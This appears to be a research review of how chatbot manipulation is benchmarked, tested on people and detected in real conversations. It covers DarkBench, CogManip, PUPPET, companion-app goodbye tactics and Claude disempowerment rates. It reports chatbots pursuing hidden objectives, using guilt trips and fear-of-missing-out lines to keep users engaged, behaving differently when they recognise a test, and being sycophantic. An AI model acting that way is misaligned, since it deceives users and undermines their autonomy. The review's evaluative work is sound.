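Harmful generation doesn't belong in a measure of manipulation. If a chatbot writes a persuasive essay in favour of starvation diets at a user's request, it has done something dangerous, but it hasn't manipulated that user. Kran and colleagues defend the category by arguing that such content is always undesirable, but that is a reason to test for it separately.

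DarkBench also leaves out some clearer cases of manipulation. Kran and colleagues excluded confirmshaming (making people feel guilty for declining something) because they thought chatbots rarely did it and it would be hard to measure. But most of the companion apps in the 2025 study used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye.

### Whether judges favour their own family

If a judge is lenient towards models from its own company, a ranking could partly reflect who supplied the judge. DarkBench used three judges, so its results can be checked for this bias. On average, the four Claude models scored 17 points lower than the other ten when Claude was the judge, 18 points lower with Gemini and 22 points lower with GPT-4o. Their good results don't depend on having a Claude judge.

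Kran and colleagues found that the Gemini judge seemed lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias. It scored them 7 points below the other models, while the Claude judge scored them 4 points below and the GPT-4o judge 4 points above. These differences are small compared with the overall gap in strictness between the judges. The average rate for Gemini models was 14% from the Gemini judge, 11% from the Claude judge and 32% from the GPT-4o judge. PersuSafety gives no sign of favouritism, since its Claude judge found heavy use of unethical strategies by Claude.

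*CogManip* is more exposed to this problem because GPT-4o is its only judge and GPT-5.4 is its main example of a capable model that behaves well. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations, including some of GPT-5.4's. After adjusting for how generously each person scored, the researchers found a correlation of 0.459 between the human scores and the judge's. The square of that is 0.21, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The correlation is certainly not due to chance, and the researchers describe it as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise in the human scores, which ranged from 0 to 120 for some annotators. A pooled correlation also doesn't show whether people would have ranked GPT-5.4 below the other four capable models.

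The prompt for *CogManip*'s judge also raises the scores by instructing it not to give zeros lightly, to find as many strategies as possible in each turn, and to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model planned it. These instructions may be sensible for catching subtle manipulation, but they make a total of 30 hard to interpret. The paper acknowledges that judging covert tactics is partly subjective and that an automated judge may miss the most subtle ones.

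A majority vote, as in DarkBench+, prevents any one judge from deciding a result. It doesn't help if all the judges miss the same kinds of manipulation, which only a comparison with human labels would reveal.

### Whether simulated users react like people

In *CogManip*, GPT-4o plays the user, with instructions that give it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the AI targets one of the user's weaknesses. The judge then rates how well the user resisted. The researchers report a correlation of −0.89 between that rating and the total manipulation score, and conclude that stronger manipulation has more impact. But the correlation is poor evidence about which tactics work on people, because the simulated user is told roughly when to give in and the same judge produces both numbers in a single response. The researchers also acknowledge that simulated users may not capture people's unpredictable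 emotions or the ways they resist.

Simulated users can also be too agreeable. Liu, Xu and colleagues left out persuasion for good causes, such as charity, because their simulated targets agreed so easily that the persuader needed no strategy.

Real people may also give few signs of noticing manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people took part in conversations with planted dark patterns, and 80% never flagged one.

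These problems matter less for measuring propensity than for measuring efficacy, because propensity depends on what the chatbot writes. They still matter somewhat, because the chatbot's next message depends on how the user responds. In PersuSafety, the conversation ends when the target accepts, so if the target gives in at the first request, researchers never see the threats the model might have made later. A more stubborn simulated user could make the same model look much more manipulative. Researchers could at least run each scenario with several kinds of user, as Liu, Xu and colleagues did with five personalities, and compare some of the results with conversations between chatbots and real people.

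### Whether a model behaves differently in a test

GPT-5.4's core scores stayed steady whatever objective it received, which could mean that its training works or that it recognised the test. A list of the user's vulnerabilities and a hidden performance target, followed by a demand for a written strategy, doesn't look much like a normal business's instructions. Many of DarkBench's prompts are almost as recognisable, such as a request to compare the chatbot's own abilities objectively with other models'. A model that behaved well only when it recognised such prompts would get a misleadingly good score.

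Tests could also overstate how often a chatbot manipulates people. A model that treats a scenario as role-play might write manipulative lines because the scene seems to call for them, as a novelist would, but never do so with a customer. This is more of a concern when the instructions practically tell it to play a manipulator. In ChatbotManip, annotators judged three-quarters of the conversations manipulative even when the chatbot was told only to be persuasive.

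Neither DarkBench nor *CogManip* includes a test for this. Researchers could rewrite the same scenario as an ordinary system prompt, with a company name, a refund policy, a sales target and other routine details, and see whether the rate of manipulative replies changes. They could also add a sentence saying the conversation is a test. If that lowers the rate, the model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. If it doesn't, the model may have recognised the test already or may behave the same way regardless, so researchers would still need to compare its replies with those from real use.

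The table compares the seven projects. The rates and scores in the last column measure different things, so they don't form a ranking.

| Benchmark | Input | Judge | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative Expression Recognition, Pihlakas | Any transcript | An OpenAI model with a list of labels | None reported | A working tool, but no benchmark results |
| DarkBench, Kran and colleagues | 660 fixed prompts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, separately | 14 | Dark patterns in 32%, 43% or 48% of replies, depending on the judge |
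| DarkBench+, Liu, Jing and colleagues | 2,088 fixed prompts in Chinese and English | Majority of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-Flash | Nearly 40 | Average rates of 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English |
| DarkPatterns-LLM, Asif and colleagues | 401 prompts with ready-made replies | None, since the tested models do the classifying | 6 | Weakest at recognising harm to autonomy (about 71%) |
| PersuSafety, Liu, Xu and colleagues | 572 persuasion tasks with a simulated target | People for refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies | 8 | The model that refused most still used many unethical strategies when it accepted |
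| *CogManip* | 1,000 scenarios with a hidden goal and a simulated user | GPT-4o | 13 | Four models averaged above 30 out of 150 |
| ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 809 metrics with simulated teenagers and adults | An LLM judge, with expert review of some cases | 10 | Models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of tests for harm |

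## Measuring whether flagged text changes beliefs and actions

Testing whether manipulative text works requires participants who don't know the chatbot's goal, a record of their prior views, and a comparison group. Three recent experiments had all of these, and none found a simple link between how manipulative a chatbot was and how much it influenced people.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). Participants first rated their view of a question from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, and the rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns.

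The cards and the chatbots all presented arguments for one side. For the explicit steering group, the system prompt gave Gemini a hidden goal and instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics. For the non-explicit steering group, the prompt gave it the hidden goal but no tactics, and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

In the policy experiments, an American participant might discuss whether local police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, people divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

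The study used two measures of belief. People who started against the assigned side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Everyone else counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

Participants could then take one free action, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and one that cost money. The paid action was to donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their investment plan, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end. In finance and health, spending money is a less direct sign of influence, because people paid for the plan or supplement they had settled on, which wasn't necessarily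 the one the chatbot had promoted.

### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the policy experiments, 371 people in the explicit steering group strengthened their belief and 289 didn't. Among those who read cards, 312 did and 354 didn't. The odds ratio is therefore

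$$\frac{371/289}{312/354} \approx \frac{1.284}{0.881} \approx 1.46.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.17 to 1.81, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With the chatbot, 56% of people strengthened their belief, compared with 47% with the cards. This outcome was therefore only about 20% more common with the chatbot, not 46% more common as the ratio of 1.46 might suggest.

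Percentages are easier to compare. Those in the table come from the published counts.

| Subject | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
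| | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| | Staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| | Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbots changed people's stated views more than their actions. In public policy, they beat the cards by 14 to 18 percentage points at getting people to change sides, but by less than 3 points at getting them to donate, and the difference in donations wasn't significant.

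### What the instruction to manipulate added

In public policy, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbot groups, even though the manipulative chatbot used far more tactics than the goal-only one. The results rule out a very large extra effect but not a moderate one. The rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in how many people changed sides runs from about 3 points higher with the goal-only chatbot to nearly 10 points higher with the manipulative one.

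Both chatbots also used manipulative tactics, so the comparison was between more manipulation and less. Tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it. If tactics were randomly distributed across replies, at least one would appear in 84% of five-reply conversations with explicit steering and 37% of those without it.

The finding that extra manipulation made no difference holds only for public policy. In finance, explicit steering strengthened beliefs in significantly more people than non-explicit steering did (49% against 42%). In health, it had a larger effect on both belief measures, with a gap of 14 percentage points for changing sides.

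Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the tactics caused the difference in health. The two prompts may also have differed in more than tactics, since one of them banned deception. People disliked the health chatbot, rating its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5 when it was given only a goal (non-explicit steering) and 3.2 when it was also told to use tactics (explicit steering), compared with about 4.2 for both policy chatbots. The researchers suspect that safety training made Gemini stick closely to its instructions when discussing health. Telling it to use more tactics may have worked partly by making it less dull.

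Comparing odds ratios across topics can also mislead, because each ratio depends on how well the cards worked in that topic. With explicit steering, the health chatbot strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of people than the finance chatbot did (59% against 49%), but its odds ratio for strengthened belief was much lower (1.04 against 4.76). The cards worked well in health, where they looked like reviews from a focus group, and badly in finance, where they looked like analysts' opinions.

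Results also differed between the UK, the US and India in all 12 tests, one for each outcome in each subject. Indian participants were more likely than the others to act or pay in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A study that measured only beliefs would have ranked the countries differently from one that measured only actions.

### How far to trust the tactic counts

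The 30.3% and 8.8% figures depend on an LLM judge. To check the judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowdworkers, and more from experts and their own team, on 499 replies from 271 conversations. On clear cases, the judge's precision was 92.8% and its recall was 93.8%. On the harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, precision fell to 69.9%.

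Experts also labelled a few of the hard replies. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15, while their agreement with laypeople was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. But 0.15 is also very low, so it isn't clear that anyone's labels are very reliable on borderline replies.

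Explicit steering surely produced more tactics, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If the judge caught every tactic but also wrongly flagged 5% of clean replies in both groups, the true rates would be about 26.6% and 4.0%. The ratio would then be nearly seven to one instead of the reported three and a half to one.

The researchers also ran the policy conversations with simulated participants, and tactics were more than twice as common as with real people, at 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without it. This is a concern for behaviour benchmarks that use a model to play the user. In a version run only in simulation, Gemini's only goal was to help the participant decide, and 1.9% of its replies contained a tactic.

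Making people doubt the information around them, such as the news, and disparaging an out-group were each associated with more belief change. No tactic was significantly associated with what people signed or paid for. These are only correlations, since Gemini chose its tactics in response to what people said.

### PUPPET and its hidden incentives

*The Hidden Puppet Master* presents PUPPET, a taxonomy of emotional manipulation with a dataset of conversations. Under this taxonomy, whether something is manipulation depends on how hidden the influence is, which weaknesses it exploits (these may involve emotions, social norms or attention), and how closely it targets the individual. Whether the manipulation is wrong depends on whose interests the hidden incentive serves, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user could undo the result, and how much power each side has. A message doesn't need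 every feature to count as manipulation.

The 1,035 participants, all from the UK or the US, rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4o. Someone who asked whether mental health apps help people, for example, rated the claim that paid tools generally work better than free practices. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of six versions of the chatbot:

| | Used the person's profile | Gave generic advice |
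|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden incentive | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Prosocial hidden incentive | Version 2 | Version 4 |
| No hidden incentive | Version 5 | Version 6 |

The profile included the person's personality, moral values and life goals. A harmful incentive might be to sell something or make the person more dependent on the chatbot, while a prosocial one might be to encourage healthy coping.

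People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). The researchers overstate this by describing them as "twice as likely" to do so. For example, if 40% of the comparison group moved toward the harmful belief, an odds ratio of 2.01 would mean that 57% of the harmful-incentive group did, not 80%. If the comparison group included people whose chatbot had a prosocial incentive, some of the difference may have come from those people moving away from the harmful belief.

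### Detection prompts against real belief change

The PUPPET researchers had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier detection work. They then checked whether the scores correlated with how far each person's rating had moved, in either direction.

| Prompt | Output | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Manipulative or not | −0.022 |
| PersuSafety | Any unethical strategy or none | −0.023 |
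| CLAIM | Manipulative or not | 0.039 |
| PersuSafety | Persuasiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |

Of the four measures, only the persuasiveness rating correlated significantly with belief change, and it is the only one not meant to detect manipulation. The correlation was weak, at 0.137. Squaring that gives about 0.02, so the rating accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in how participants ranked by belief change.

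One possible excuse for the near-zero results is measurement error, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. If $R_d$ and $R_b$ are the reliabilities of the detector and the belief measure, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_d R_b}.$$

If both reliabilities were 0.5, noise would halve the correlation. Correcting for that would change MentalManip's correlation from −0.022 to −0.044, which is still close to zero.

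Detector error is a more plausible explanation for a weak correlation between flags and belief change if the detectors were very unreliable, and they may have been. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o with a plain prompt flagged about 72% of harmless film dialogues. When a detector flags nearly everything, its flags reveal little about which texts change beliefs. The PUPPET chatbots recorded which tactic they used in each reply, so researchers could compare that record with the belief changes without using a detector.

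These data could also show the effects of single tactics better than the Gemini conversations can. Before each reply, the software picked three tactics at random, and the manipulative chatbots could use one of them or none. The tactics available therefore didn't depend on how the user was reacting. Comparing people by which tactics were available, instead of which ones the chatbot used, would remove much of the uncertainty about cause and effect.

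### Predicting the change directly

The researchers next tested whether four models, all from 2025 or earlier, could predict each person's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far higher than with the detection prompts.

| Prediction | Correlation | Average miss, in points | Average error, in points |
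|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

These results look less impressive when compared with simply predicting "no change" for every participant. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, so that prediction would miss by 15.7 points on average. Only GPT-4o clearly beats it, by 1.4 points, and Llama does worse. The models are partly right about whose ratings move more, but they often predicted changes for the many people whose ratings barely moved.

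Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating. A person who starts at 95 has little room to go up, and a model could use that without understanding the conversation. Researchers could measure how much the conversation adds to the prediction by comparing the models with a formula that uses only the first rating.

GPT-4o predicted final ratings that were slightly too low, while Llama and Gemini predicted ratings that were too high. Giving the models people's personal profiles raised DeepSeek's correlation slightly, from 0.38 to 0.42, and made almost no difference to the others.

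GPT-4o's predictions were best for personalised chatbots with harmful incentives, where the correlation reached 0.54. All four models did worst on personalised chatbots with prosocial incentives, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. The researchers suggest that persuasion is easier to predict when the strategy is more obvious. If so, such predictions would be less useful for detecting subtle manipulation.

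### A hidden objective without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI assistant needs to know manipulative tactics to manipulate people's decisions. Each of the 233 participants made three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or about emotional problems (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a probable scam, an expensive product with unnecessary features, and a cheap product with costly subscription fees.

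Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the assistant was neutral. Another had a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and 0 for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Assistant | Shifted to a harmful purchase | Shifted to a harmful way of coping |
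|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden objective. The table's figures are probably correct because, unlike the abstract's, they reproduce the effect sizes that Sabour and colleagues report.

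The list of strategies made almost no difference, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives alone are enough to cause harm. But their second assistant was also instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality, including any vulnerabilities, and to choose a strategy before each reply. It may well have used manipulative tactics without being given the list. The experiment shows that GPT-4o didn't need to be taught how to manipulate people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o succeeded without manipulative language.

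The groups were also small. The percentages imply that about 38 people used each of the two manipulative shopping assistants, so the study could easily have missed a 10-point difference between them. There may be a difference, because the strategies increased the assistant's effect on participants' ratings of the options in the financial decisions but reduced it in the emotional ones.

The list may have made the shopping assistant's manipulation easier to notice. In written feedback, about 29% of people who used the assistant with the list (11 people) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% (5 people) for the assistant without the list and nobody for the neutral one. With so few people, the difference is only suggestive. Most people still found both manipulative assistants helpful.

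The third assistant mostly used pleasant strategies. It used pleasure induction, or trying to make people feel good, in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. Guilt trips appeared in 5% and 2% respectively, so a detector trained on threats and accusations would miss most of the manipulation.

### Small shifts, low stakes and one conversation

All three experiments have limits that could hide a link between tactics and effects. In PUPPET, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, but this figure counts movement in both directions, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. The published effect size implies that the average rating rose by only about 3 points. Someone who rated the same statement twice, 20 minutes apart, might easily be a few points off without any persuasion. Everyone in PUPPET talked to a chatbot, so there was no group that could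 show how much ratings drift without a conversation.

Participants may also report what they think the researchers want to hear. Akbulut and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people to back their beliefs with small amounts of their own money, at most a few dollars. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, participants made choices for an imaginary user and lost nothing if they chose badly.

Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may be easier to sway when a mistake has no consequences, but a chatbot can't exploit a money worry that someone doesn't have. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, and the PUPPET researchers avoided extreme or high-stakes harms. These were sensible ethical decisions, but as a result the studies provide little evidence about the people whom manipulation is most likely to hurt.

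None of the three studies followed up with participants later. A single conversation can have lasting effects. The PUPPET paper cites Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Using a companion app for months could also make someone dependent on it, and a guilt trip that fails on the first evening might work weeks later.

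### If tactics and effects come apart

These results may mean that tactic detectors look for the wrong thing. A chatbot with a one-sided goal can persuade people by choosing which true facts to mention. Akbulut and colleagues cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that putting more factual information in a chatbot's replies increased political persuasion more than personalising them or using a larger model did. If a customer buys the wrong insurance because a chatbot told her only true facts that favoured one policy, there may be no tactic to flag. An auditor would do better to look for an undisclosed objective, or to compare what customers chose with what suited them.

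This reading fits Susser and colleagues' view of manipulation as hidden influence, because it places the problem in the concealed goal rather than the wording. But it goes further than the evidence supports. The health experiments did find that instructions to manipulate changed more minds, Sabour and colleagues' plain assistant was free to use tactics, and the detection prompts may have been poor detectors. An experiment that gave two groups the same goal and the same facts and varied only the tactics would settle the question, but nobody has run one yet.

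The other reading is that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Suppose the airline assistant plays on a customer's money worries and she takes the refund anyway. She has lost nothing, but the assistant has still treated her badly, much as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Noggle's original account supports this reading because it defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do. Akbulut and colleagues also count every manipulative attempt as a process harm, whatever the outcome.

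This is a good reason to keep counting tactics, but only as a measure of how a chatbot treats people. It also makes accurate labels more important, because no outcome can confirm that something went wrong. If experts and the judge barely agree about borderline replies, an accusation based only on those replies is weak.

The two readings are compatible, and together they imply that a high count is more informative than a low one. If a company finds guilt trips in 30% of its assistant's replies, it has a reason to change the system prompt even if no customer ever gave in to one. But finding none doesn't show that the assistant is harmless, because an assistant with a hidden sales target may be able to meet it without them.

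## Searching real conversations for manipulation

In benchmarks and experiments, researchers control the chatbot's instructions, the user's messages or both. To estimate how often a product's users encounter manipulation, they need text from the product itself. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations from a fixed period. A sample of complaints would only give a rate for complaints.
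2. Remove names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal data. This never works completely, because a detailed story about a divorce can identify a couple without naming them.
3. Run a detector, usually an LLM judge, on every conversation.
4. Have people label a random subset without seeing the detector's output.
5. Use their labels to correct the detector's count.

### Correcting a raw flag rate

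Suppose that a detector flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, a raw rate $p$ of 5%. On the conversations that people labelled, it found 80% of the manipulative ones (its recall, $r$) and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate, $f$). If $\pi$ is the true share of manipulative conversations, then

$$p = r\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{p-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.05-0.02}{0.80-0.02} \approx 0.038.$$

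About 385 of the conversations are therefore manipulative. The detector found 308 of them and missed 77, and its other 192 flags were false alarms.

The answer depends heavily on $f$. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, the same 500 flags would imply a true rate of only 1.3%, and with 5% they would be consistent with no manipulation at all. A small check can't measure $f$ precisely enough, because even if the detector flagged none of 50 conversations that people had read and judged harmless, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

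The error rates also have to be measured on similar conversations, since detectors often do worse on new material. A safer method is to label a random sample of the flagged conversations and another of the unflagged ones. In this example, 62% of the flags would be right and 0.8% of the unflagged conversations would be misses. But a sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain only about eight misses, so the estimated miss count would still be rough.

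### Saying goodbye to a companion app

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested how six apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish) reply when a user says goodbye. A GPT model wrote the user's messages, so only the apps' side of each conversation was real, although the abstract describes "real farewells". After four exchanges in a new conversation, the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read every reply, so they didn't need an automatic detector.

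The two readers sorted the replies into six tactics. Their agreement (alpha) was at least 0.91 for every app, far higher than for most tactic labels in other datasets. The task was narrow because every reply followed a goodbye, and the readers had developed the categories themselves from the same replies.

The published manipulation rate of 37.4% excludes Flourish, whose 200 replies contained no manipulation. Including them would lower the rate to 31%. The paper's closing discussion describes the rate as "nearly half", which its own counts don't support.

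The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot sent either a neutral reply or a manipulative one copied from the apps, after which they could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines these results with those from the audit.

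| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
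| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The fear-of-missing-out reply produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral one, although that was just over three extra messages. Participants' ratings of their feelings suggest that they didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages for every tactic but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Guilt didn't explain the extra messages or the extra time. In 75% of the 250 conversations reviewed in which people had replied again, the person repeated that they were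 leaving.

A weakness of the comparison is that the neutral reply ends the conversation, while "one more thing" practically requires the answer "What is it?" An honest question, such as whether to save the chat, might also have kept people talking. Without such a control, it is hard to separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving a conversation unfinished.

In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. It therefore doesn't depend on much of a relationship, though the experiment didn't test months of use.

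The clingy and coercive replies made people much more likely to say they would quit. The fear-of-missing-out reply didn't, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral one. A company that responded only to complaints and cancellations might remove the clingy and coercive replies but keep the fear-of-missing-out reply, which was the most effective tactic. Noticing the tactic may offer some protection. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk on this research, reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity.

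### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied a detector to 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic led the study.

They looked for situational disempowerment, meaning that people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they rated each conversation's *potential* for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

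This is broader than manipulation. A man who has Claude write every message to his girlfriend and sends them unchanged is handing over decisions that reflect his values, even if Claude uses no manipulative tactic. In most of the conversations with distortion potential, users asked for the validation, verdict or script they received.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe | Moderate or severe |
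|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 0.5% |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.9% |

Sharma and colleagues give the first severe rate as 0.076% and place the other two between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The more exact figures for those two come from a summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*. The figures in the last column are the number of conversations the researchers grouped for closer analysis divided by the sample size, so they are too low if the researchers left any out.

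The detector first used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to screen out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the distortions and four for conditions that might make them more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second measure is lenient, because "severe" counts as agreeing with "moderate", and the headline results are rates of severe cases.

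The screening stage also missed some cases. In a test on 5,000 other conversations, it discarded 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for any distortion. If it missed severe reality distortion equally often, the corrected rate would be 0.076% ÷ 0.883, or about 0.086%.

False alarms could matter much more. The severe reality distortion rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those Opus rated. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 100 of the conversations it rated, these errors alone could account for the whole figure, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule that out. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

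The differences between topics are large enough to take seriously. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. However, a detector may also raise more false alarms in conversations about breakups than in those about software bugs.

Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, in some cases ending relationships because of it. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their values, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

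### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The share fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own, and these signs often included regret.

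User satisfaction is therefore a poor warning sign of false beliefs, because people who don't know they are wrong have no reason to complain. But the ratings don't prove that users liked the distortion, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Distortion potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, particularly around June. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any one cause. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the people leaving feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

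### Other studies of real use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a random sample of one million conversations involved requests for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports sycophancy, such as excessive praise or giving in when challenged, in 9% of these guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Overall, sycophantic guidance conversations made up only about 0.5% of all conversations.

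Outside researchers can ask people for their chat logs instead. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, according to Small (2026), in *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages. What They Found Is Disturbing*. That figure is almost no evidence about typical users, because the researchers recruited people who felt harmed, and they excluded logs that showed no delusions. But the logs cover long periods of use, so unlike a random sample of single conversations, they can show how a delusion develops.

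### Intent, lasting harm and other products

A well-checked rate shows how often a pattern occurs in one product over a certain period, but not why. The companion-app researchers leave open whether the manipulative goodbyes come from training, developers' prompts or some side effect, and whether the designers know about them. They suggest that Flourish behaved better because it is designed for wellbeing instead of retention. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app and may differ from the others in many ways.

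Detecting lasting harm requires following people over time. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied 51 daily chatbot users in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, say realistic evidence about cumulative use is scarce. Researchers can also combine transcripts with surveys, as a Stanford team did with more than 1,000 Character.AI users. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends or relatives to rely on. But unhappy people may also turn to chatbots more, so this doesn't show that the chatbots made them unhappy.

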